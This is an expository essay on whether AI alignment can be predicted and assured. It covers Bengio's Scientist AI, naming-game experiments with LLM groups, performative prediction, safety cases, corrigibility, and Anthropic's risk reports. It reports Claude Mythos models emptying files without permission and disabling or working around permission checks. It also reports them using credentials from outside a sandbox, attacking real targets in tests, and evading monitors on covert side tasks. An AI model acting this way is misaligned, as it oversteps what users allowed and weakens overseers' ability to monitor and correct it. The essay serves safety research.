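Another proposal uses a second AI to judge harm, so that harm doesn't have to be formally defined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI could escape human control only if it had intelligence, goals and the means to act. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that has intelligence but no goals, and can only give the probability that a statement is true. It could check another AI's proposed actions and block any whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold.

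People can ask this system questions in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate "harm" into mathematics. This makes the guarantee weaker, because it then depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Even with perfect estimates, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would allow up to 100 harmful actions in a million on average.

An AI that judges others must also be honest. Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective whose single best solution is the correct probability given the data and the AI's starting assumptions. A system that reached this solution could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. But real training only gets close to the best solution. People could also turn the system into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to reach some goal and carries out the answers.

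Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the problem of imperfect training. Their design has two main rules. The training data records most text as a claim that somebody made, so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. And training never rewards a prediction for what happens after the system gives it. They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

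P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

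The limit is useful only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false judgements that fit together. Suppose it takes nine, and a randomly chosen predictor has a 10 per cent chance of making each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of all nine is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. But if one mistaken belief could cause all nine, the chance might be close to 10 per cent.

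They expect C to be small because training contains no signal about the consequences of predictions. Emergent misalignment is a reason for caution, because it arose from training examples that never mentioned ethics. The comparison isn't exact, since that model had learned to imitate text, which the new design is meant to avoid. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It says the researchers have proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

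This guarantee is less structural than the limit on spending, because the payment gate works with any model, whereas the argument for the Scientist AI depends on what kind of model training is likely to produce. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It applies to a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it would hold if several interacted.

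## Do many interacting agents remain predictable?

Most of the evidence so far concerns one AI system at a time, but many companies now run groups of agents that read one another's messages and work on the same files. A group can behave in ways that nobody would expect from testing its members individually. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on agents that had coordinated in ways their developers had not planned.

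Two behaviours that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. Suppose one coding agent adds "old" to the name of every folder it has finished with, so that other agents leave it alone. A second agent deletes folders with "old" in their names when the disk is full. Each agent may pass its own tests, but if they share a disk, the second will delete the first's finished work when the disk fills up.

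Mistakes can spread through imitation, because an agent may treat what others have done as evidence of what is right, and each new imitator adds to that evidence. Copies of one model are also poor checks on one another, because they share flaws. If three agents check every deletion and each misses 10 per cent of the bad ones, 1 bad deletion in 1,000 gets past all three when their errors are unrelated, but 1 in 10 does when they all miss the same ones. Agents may also take on roles that nobody gave them. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, for example, describes differences between agents that arise from their interactions.

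### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether groups of language models would develop conventions. They usually put 24 copies of one model in a group and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five rounds but wasn't told it was part of a group.

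Whole groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, including Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even with models that had shown no clear preference in their first choices. When Llama 3 agents could choose only Q or M, all 40 groups settled on M.

The researchers call this collective bias without individual bias. In Llama 3.1, they traced it to how the model responds to failure. The model picked M as its first choice in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. But if it had played M and then Q, and had failed to match its partner both times, it picked M next in 85 per cent of cases. After failing with Q and then M, it picked Q in only 45 per cent. So each agent did have a bias, but a test of its first choice could not reveal it.

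The team then added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a similar experiment with 194 people, in which the tipping point was about 25 per cent.

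These findings support predictions of different kinds:

| Prediction | Kind | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A group will settle on one name. | Pattern | True of all four models |
| This Llama 3 group will choose M over Q. | Specific | Right in 40 of 40 runs |
| This Llama 3 group will choose F over J. | Specific | Right in 24 of 40 runs |
| A large enough committed minority will overturn a convention. | Pattern | True, but the size needed varied from 2 to 67 per cent |

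Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the original team responded that every model, when asked, answered that it was playing against one opponent. Repeating the first successful letter forever would be sensible against one opponent, but it would prevent a group from agreeing. Recognising the game also wouldn't be enough to work out which letter should win. This is a good defence of the finding of collective bias. Agreement itself is less surprising, since the game rewards matching and a simple mathematical model had already predicted it.

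### Calculating the group from its members

If the bias lies in how an agent reacts to its history, we should be able to predict the group's behaviour by measuring those reactions. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did this for games with two names in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. An agent that remembers up to five rounds can have 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded a model's probability of choosing each name after each history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run with real models.

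For very large groups, they replaced the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents with history k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with history i will have history k after meeting an agent with history j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term is the rate at which agents leave history k, and the second is the rate at which others arrive at it.

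Bigger groups were more predictable. In small groups, a few chance matches early on could decide the result. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same name, as the equation predicted. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of names. Similarly, chance matters less on Weaver's billiard table as the number of balls grows.

A group's predictable choice could still be the opposite of what a single agent would choose. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The pattern prediction that groups will agree also had exceptions. Large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more".

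Agreement can be harder in larger groups, depending on what information the agents have. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites experiments in which agents could agree on an arbitrary choice only below a critical group size. Those agents could see the state of the whole group, whereas agents in the naming game knew only their own recent rounds.

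The details of an agent's surroundings also matter on social networks. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents deciding whether to share political posts. Each agent learned how many of its contacts had shared a post, then answered yes or no. When 2 out of 10 contacts had shared the post, an agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 out of 100 had shared it, the same proportion, an agent shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

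To predict how far a post would spread, the researchers first measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent with k contacts shares the post when m of them have. An agent gets a new chance to share each time another contact does, so its total probability of having shared is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

For example, if the first three chances have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the total probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. Forecasts based on these measurements closely matched the full simulations, including the number of initial sharers a post needed to spread widely through the network. Forecasts that used an average response, ignoring how many contacts an agent had, were often badly wrong.

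Near a tipping point, even good measurements may not be enough for accurate prediction. If each extra sharer leads on average to g more, and g is below 1, one extra sharer eventually adds 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g), sharers in total. A small error in the predicted number of sharers is therefore multiplied by 2 when g is 0.5 and by 20 when g is 0.95.

Baumann and Starnini point out that their success was expected, because their agents had no memory and responded only to the post and the two numbers. They tested one small model with one set of instructions, and still needed about two million queries per post. Memory makes the task much larger. With ten names instead of two, the last five rounds of the naming game have 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible histories. Nobody could make such a table for coding agents that read one another's files. A forecaster would have to find a shorter description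 of their histories that still predicts what they do.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The agents in these experiments never learned what the researchers had predicted. Outside experiments, people and AI systems can respond to a forecast, or to a system that acts on one. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why better prediction can't replace taking part in cooperation. The paper calls an AI "solipsistic" if its designers treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. In its example, booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables.

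They describe such strategies as self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change it. If θ is how hard the system exploits the pattern, J its performance in real use and π_j the behaviour of actor j, then

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + Σ_j (∂J/∂π_j)(dπ_j/dθ).

The first term is the direct gain and the second is the effect of everyone else's responses. The strategy backfires if the harm from those responses exceeds the direct gain. Trivedi and colleagues assume that the responses are harmful and large enough for this to happen, so their proof shows under what conditions the strategy backfires but not how often those conditions occur. Responses can also help, as in the naming game, where agents scored more points because their partners adapted to them.

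They argue against relying on prediction because a new system creates situations with no precedent, and there are too many combinations of actors to model. People may also change their behaviour because they expect the system to predict it. Simulated deployment has a version of this problem, since it replays messages that people wrote to an earlier model. They also argue that even a perfect forecast wouldn't give its owner the right to decide for everyone else. People accept rules partly because they can challenge them, and they may resist a system that doesn't let them.

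The claim that people respond to forecasts is an old one. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in the 1950s. Suppose a traffic service publishes a forecast p of the share of drivers who will use a bridge, and the actual share is then

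R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

If the service forecasts that 80 per cent of drivers will use the bridge, so many avoid it that only 32 per cent do. But if it forecasts 50 per cent, exactly 50 per cent use the bridge. The 50 per cent forecast is an equilibrium, because people's response to it makes it true. Such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the response.

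Real responses to a forecast may change abruptly. If every driver avoids the bridge when the forecast is 50 per cent or more and takes it otherwise, no forecast can come true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think the theorem rarely applies because of such changes.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can be right on average despite jumps if they can choose their forecasts partly at random. The traffic service could publish 49 per cent on half of all days and 51 per cent on the others. The bridge would be full when the forecast was 49 per cent and empty when it was 51 per cent, so the average forecast would match the average outcome. But the forecasts would be useless to a driver because they would never be close on any given day.

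An accurate forecast can also be harmful to publish. Imagine a bank whose chance of failing always equals the published forecast, because worried customers withdraw their money. If the forecast is 50 per cent, the bank fails half the time, unpredictably. Forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent are both perfectly accurate, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to choose 0, which would save the bank.

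Rewarding accuracy can encourage false forecasts. Suppose another bank's chance of failing rises evenly with the forecast, from 20 per cent if the forecast is 0 per cent to 80 per cent if it is 100 per cent. Only a forecast of 50 per cent matches the chance it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 0 per cent is false but has a lower expected squared error, 0.2, because it makes the outcome less uncertain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that this problem is common, even under scoring rules that normally reward honesty. Bengio and colleagues designed the training of their Scientist AI to avoid it.

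So people can be predictable even though they respond to forecasts, and a developer can avoid the problem altogether by keeping a forecast private and not acting on it. Trivedi and colleagues themselves expect the responses to AI to be "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", which is a pattern prediction. Their argument about choosing between outcomes is stronger. When several forecasts would come true, somebody has to decide which future to bring about, and improving the forecasting model doesn't determine whose interests should count.

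### AI as a complex system

Some AI safety researchers think the field should borrow more from the study of complex systems, in which many parts interact and the whole behaves in ways that no part does alone. They count trained networks, AI companies and the wider society as such systems. They argue that studying each part separately misses feedback between the parts, and that looking for a single root cause of an accident is usually a mistake. They recommend working on conditions that have made other dangerous technologies safer, such as backup systems, less time pressure, and a culture in which people take safety seriously.

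A common complaint is that this approach explains a lot but makes few testable forecasts. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, warn that researchers can always find a theory to fit an event after it happens. They cite a saying among economists that no theory can predict an economic crisis, but theories that explain one are everywhere.

Research on complex systems has produced testable predictions, including May's condition for food webs and forecasts of which name a group would choose and how far a post would spread. For the two forecasts, researchers measured one agent at a time, then used equations that include feedback to work out what the group would do. Their results count against the strong claim that nobody can understand a complex system by analysing its parts, at least when the parts are simple enough to measure.

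The advice about safety culture is harder to test. Supporters compare it to the advice not to smoke, which is sound even though nobody can prove that smoking caused a particular person's cancer. But doctors learned that smoking causes cancer by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Researchers can compare companies this way to study small accidents, but not to study a catastrophe that could happen only once.

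## Should a claim that a system is aligned be structural, statistical or mechanistic?

A developer has to decide whether to release a system before anyone knows how it will behave in use. A claim that the system is aligned can be based on how engineers built it, how often it has misbehaved, or an account of what happens inside it. These grounds fail in different ways, so it helps to compare them by applying each to the same claim.

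### One promise in three forms

Suppose a developer promises that its coding agent will not delete files without permission. Nobody can test this promise until its terms are defined. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a user who asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite some code, which involved deleting files, but forgot to give it a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead. "Delete" should therefore include emptying and overwriting. "Permission" should mean something a log can record, such as the user's approval of a named file.

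A structural claim might be that the operating system refuses every command from the agent that would remove or change data, unless the user has approved it in a window that the agent can't operate. The evidence would be a proof or inspection of the code that enforces this, plus a search for other routes to the data, such as a password for the company's cloud account. The developer assumes that the search found every route and that nobody has loosened the settings. One unapproved deletion would disprove the claim, because it would mean that either the code or an assumption was wrong.

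A statistical version of the promise might be that fewer than 1 session in 10,000 will include an unapproved deletion. By the rule of three, 30,000 sampled sessions without one would support this with 95 per cent confidence. The developer assumes that the sample resembles customers' work, that the grader notices deletions, and that the agent behaves the same way outside tests. A single deletion wouldn't disprove the claim, which allows up to 10 on average in 100,000 sessions. A count of 20 would be strong evidence against it, because even at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, only about 1 in 300 samples of that size would contain 20 or more.

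A mechanistic claim might be that the agent keeps an internal record of whether the user has approved a deletion, and deletes a file only if the record is positive. To support this, researchers would change the record during many tasks and check that the agent's choices change with it. They would be assuming that the record represents approval rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as a friendly tone, and that nothing else in the model can trigger a deletion. The claim is false if the agent deletes a file while the record is negative.

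Finding such a record would not be enough without those experiments. An internal warning sign was active when Mythos Preview emptied the user's files, as one had been when it deleted a test file. This time the sign was a representation of "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Transformer adds that such cases seem to have occurred only in earlier versions of the model.

| Form of claim | What it covers | How precise it is | Does it survive distribution shift? | Does it hold if the system behaves differently when tested? |
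| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | Every deletion by a blocked route, whatever the model | Exact for those routes, but no estimate of what will usually happen | Yes, while its assumptions hold | Yes, unless the system finds another route |
| Statistical | Sessions like those in the sample | A rate with a margin of error | Only if the developer can adjust for the new mix of tasks | No |
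| Mechanistic | Every session in which the same mechanism is at work | Usually a direction or a condition, seldom a rate | Yes, if the internal signal keeps its meaning | Possibly, if researchers can see how recognising a test affects the choice |

The structural claim looks best in the last two columns, but a capable agent may find the gaps in a barrier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started further agents with their permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task.

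Barriers can also fail through human error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the four incidents. It later searched about 481 million and found no other cases as serious. So a developer who relies on a barrier also needs to know how often the assumptions behind it fail, which is a statistical question.

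Even a perfect barrier doesn't show that an agent is aligned. An agent that tried to delete the client's photographs every day and failed every time would satisfy the structural claim without doing what its user intends. A structural claim supports the conclusion that a system is safe in some respect, but to call the system aligned, a developer needs evidence about what it tries to do.

### Safety cases

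Engineers in other dangerous industries seldom rely on one kind of claim. They write a *safety case*, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

A safety case splits its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the coding agent, the main claim might be that fewer than 1 session in 10 million will end with the permanent loss of a file that the user had not agreed to delete. For such a loss to happen, three things have to go wrong (the figures are invented):

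- The agent tries to delete the file without approval. Tests put this at 1 session in 10,000.
- The permission system lets the command through. An audit puts this at 1 attempt in 100.
- The backup fails. Its past record puts this at 1 time in 100.

Multiplying the three gives 1 session in 100 million, well below the claimed rate. But this is correct only if the later safeguards are no more likely to fail when the agent is trying to delete something. The permission system will usually stop an agent that deletes by mistake, but an agent determined to finish its task may look for the 1 route in 100 that is open, which could raise the second figure to nearly 1. At PocketOS, the call that erased the database also erased the backups, so the third figure there was 1. With both at 1, the rate of permanent losses would be 1 in 10,000 sessions, or 1,000 times what the developer claimed.

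A count of attempted deletions can't show whether they come from confusion or from a search for ways around the rules. An account of the mechanism could show this, and the developer would then know whether the multiplication is reasonable.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments developers could make that an advanced AI system is safe. The system might be unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls might prevent one, the system might be trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers might vouch for it. The argument from inability becomes harder to make as models improve, so developers must then rely more on the others.

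Writing a safety case can also give people false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer that wants to release a model has a similar reason to look mainly for evidence that supports releasing it.

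### Why Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low

Anthropic publishes arguments of this kind about its own models. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The rating covers only cases where the model uses its access inside an organisation to make a catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. An essay on the argument, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lists eight ways this could happen, such as hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models or copying its own weights to outside computers.

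The rating has become less favourable over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from the company's models very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026 Anthropic still called the risk very low for Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models, and in August it raised the rating to low. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the November assessment as a "delta", meaning that it updates an earlier argument instead of starting again.

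That earlier argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In simplified form, the risk from each type of misalignment is

risk = P(the misalignment exists) × (the harm it would do) × P(nobody stops it).

The report argues that at least one factor is small for every type:

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would someone stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
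| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | Not rated separately | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Not rated separately | Low | Likely |

Most of the evidence for these entries is behavioural, and so broadly statistical. It comes from tests, audits and the monitoring of Anthropic's own use of its models. For example, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

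Structural evidence mainly supports the last column, where Anthropic lists sandboxes, reviews of code changes and protection for the models' weights. Mechanistic evidence has a smaller role, which is to help researchers judge how far they can trust the behavioural results. For example, they look inside a model for signs that it recognised a test.

The argument depends almost entirely on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Observing no sabotage is good evidence that none occurred if the models lack this ability, but very weak evidence if they have it.

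An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a severe hidden misalignment has a 1 per cent chance of existing, a 10 per cent chance of leading to a workable plan, and a 10 per cent chance of getting past the monitors. The risk is then 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the model is good at hiding. The clean record no longer counts for much, so the chance that the misalignment exists goes back up to 10 per cent, and the chance of getting past the monitors rises to 90 per cent. The risk becomes 0.9 per cent, 90 times as high. If there is even a 5 per cent chance that Claim 1 is wrong, the overall risk is

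0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00055,

or about 1 in 1,800, and more than four fifths of it comes from the case in which Claim 1 is wrong.

Anthropic tests Claim 1 by instructing models to carry out forbidden side tasks while another model watches. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to beat Mythos Preview on these tests overall, according to its system card. In one test, it escaped notice in 22 per cent of attempts without written reasoning and 13.9 per cent with it. Mythos Preview escaped notice in 15 per cent of attempts in both settings, against the weaker monitor in use at the time. Anthropic concluded that its oversight was about as hard to undermine as before. Claim 1 therefore depends partly on the monitor, and stays true only if monitors improve about as fast as models.

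The *Risk Report* lists four limitations of the argument. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, evaluation awareness may be more common than it appears, and some misalignment that occurs only in certain situations may be more harmful and harder to find than expected. Evaluation awareness has since become a greater concern. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

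Models may be most likely to detect that they are being tested in the tests that matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's test awareness rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. This would do no harm if the model behaved the same way whether or not it detected a test. Anthropic asks Claude to do so in its constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. But as cheema points out, the company has published little evidence of whether Mythos 5.2 does.

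The change from "very low" to "low" also shows that an outsider could check every step of Anthropic's argument and still be unable to work out the rating from it. Anthropic made the change after learning that its models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic believed that its argument probably still supported a lower rating, but it sensibly raised the rating because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz calls such ratings "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the risk is low.

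Outsiders have had limited means of checking the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument for METR using only the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who rely only on the report can find a bad inference, but they cannot check whether someone forgot to switch on a monitor. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

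### Levins's trade-off

The ecologist Richard Levins argued in a 1966 essay, *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. A model with all three would have too many quantities to measure and equations that nobody could solve, and even the solutions would mean nothing to us. His argument suggests that no single claim about alignment can cover every situation, describe the system as it really is and give exact figures.

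Biologists therefore have to give up generality, realism or precision. A fisheries scientist can give up generality and forecast the catch of one species in one sea. A theorist can give up realism and write simple equations for any predator and its prey. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict, for example, whether a population will rise but not by how much.

The three forms of claim match these strategies fairly well. A statistical claim gives a rate that is realistic and precise, but only for one distribution of tasks. A structural limit is general and precise but unrealistic, because it allows for an agent that might do anything. Mechanistic claims about large models are usually imprecise. For example, persona vectors rank training data by risk but don't give a rate of misbehaviour.

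Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins had not defined his terms clearly enough to show that they conflict. Adding a factor to a model can make it both more general and more realistic, because the old model becomes the special case in which that factor is zero. Levins replied that he was describing scientific practice, not proving a theorem. John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg later argued that some trade-offs are real. For instance, the more exactly a model specifies a value, the fewer real systems it can fit.

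Levins's reasons apply only partly to AI. A developer can run a copy of the system, which leaves nothing to measure or solve. The copy is as realistic and precise as a model can be, and it works for every input. But it gives only one output at a time, which leaves Levins's third reason, that people would not understand the result. The trade-off therefore limits which claims people can check with the time and knowledge they have, and better tools could relax that limit. Compact proofs are already general, realistic and precise for networks small enough to understand.

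Levins's advice for handling the trade-off may be more useful than his account of it. He recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trusting the results they share. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober replied that models can agree because they share a mistake. A safety case has the same weakness if audits, monitoring and the record of earlier models all depend on Claim 1, because their agreement is then much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

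### Proof, rates, understanding or correction

The case for proof, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI, is strongest where a single failure would be a catastrophe. Nobody can estimate the rate of such failures by waiting for them to happen, and rates measured on ordinary users are a poor guide to what attackers will do. A verified barrier also stays in place when the model behind it is replaced, whereas researchers may have to explain each new model's internals from scratch.

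People who trust measured rates can reply that a proof applies only to a description of the world, and that the description of Anthropic's sealed test environment was false. They can also point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and that their patients' recoveries were good evidence that it did. An explanation of a model's internals has to predict behaviour correctly before anyone should believe it, so researchers can't avoid measuring behaviour. The case for relying on measured rates is strong when the harms are common and modest. It is weaker when the model, unlike a drug, can recognise that it is being tested.

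The best argument for understanding a model's internals is that an honest agent and one that behaves well only in tests may produce identical records, so researchers have to look inside them to find the difference. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that researchers should aim for something like a brain scan that reliably reveals a model's problems, including a tendency to deceive. Barriers may also become less reliable as models improve. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* argues that a misaligned superintelligence would overcome any barriers people put in its way. The usual objection to relying on interpretability is that the tools can't yet do what its supporters hope, and developers are releasing models now.

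Others doubt that anyone should rely so heavily on prediction. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can seldom foresee a technology's harmful effects while it is still easy to change, and that once the effects are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For the coding agent, this could mean keeping every deleted file for 30 days in a bin that the agent can't empty. If the agent wrongly deletes 20 files and users notice 19 in time, they lose only one, even though they are no better at predicting what the agent will delete.

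Anthropic's case also relies on correction. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to act many times to do serious harm, that monitors would catch at least one attempt, and that people would then step in. If each attempt had a 22 per cent chance of escaping notice, as in the covert test, the chance of five independent attempts all escaping would be about 1 in 2,000 (0.22⁵). But the attempts might not be independent, because a model that had found a blind spot could use it every time. And if the first attempt did irreversible damage, the relevant chance of escaping notice would be 22 per cent. Anthropic therefore makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats.

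A system may also resist correction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent accept being switched off, but found no complete solution. One idea was to adjust the agent's rewards so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses its off switch. Such an agent has no reason to prevent the switch from being pressed, but also no reason to keep it working, and might let it break while pursuing something else.

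Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would add that relying on correction doesn't avoid their prediction problem, because somebody still has to predict that the system will remain correctable. This is true, but that prediction can be much easier. In the bin example, the developer has to predict only that the agent can't empty the bin, which file permissions can largely ensure, and not which files it will misjudge. The advantage shrinks when a model works on its own oversight. If it helps write the monitoring software or the training data for its successor, a mistake or sabotage could damage the means of correction, and predicting that correction will still work may then be as hard as predicting the model's behaviour.
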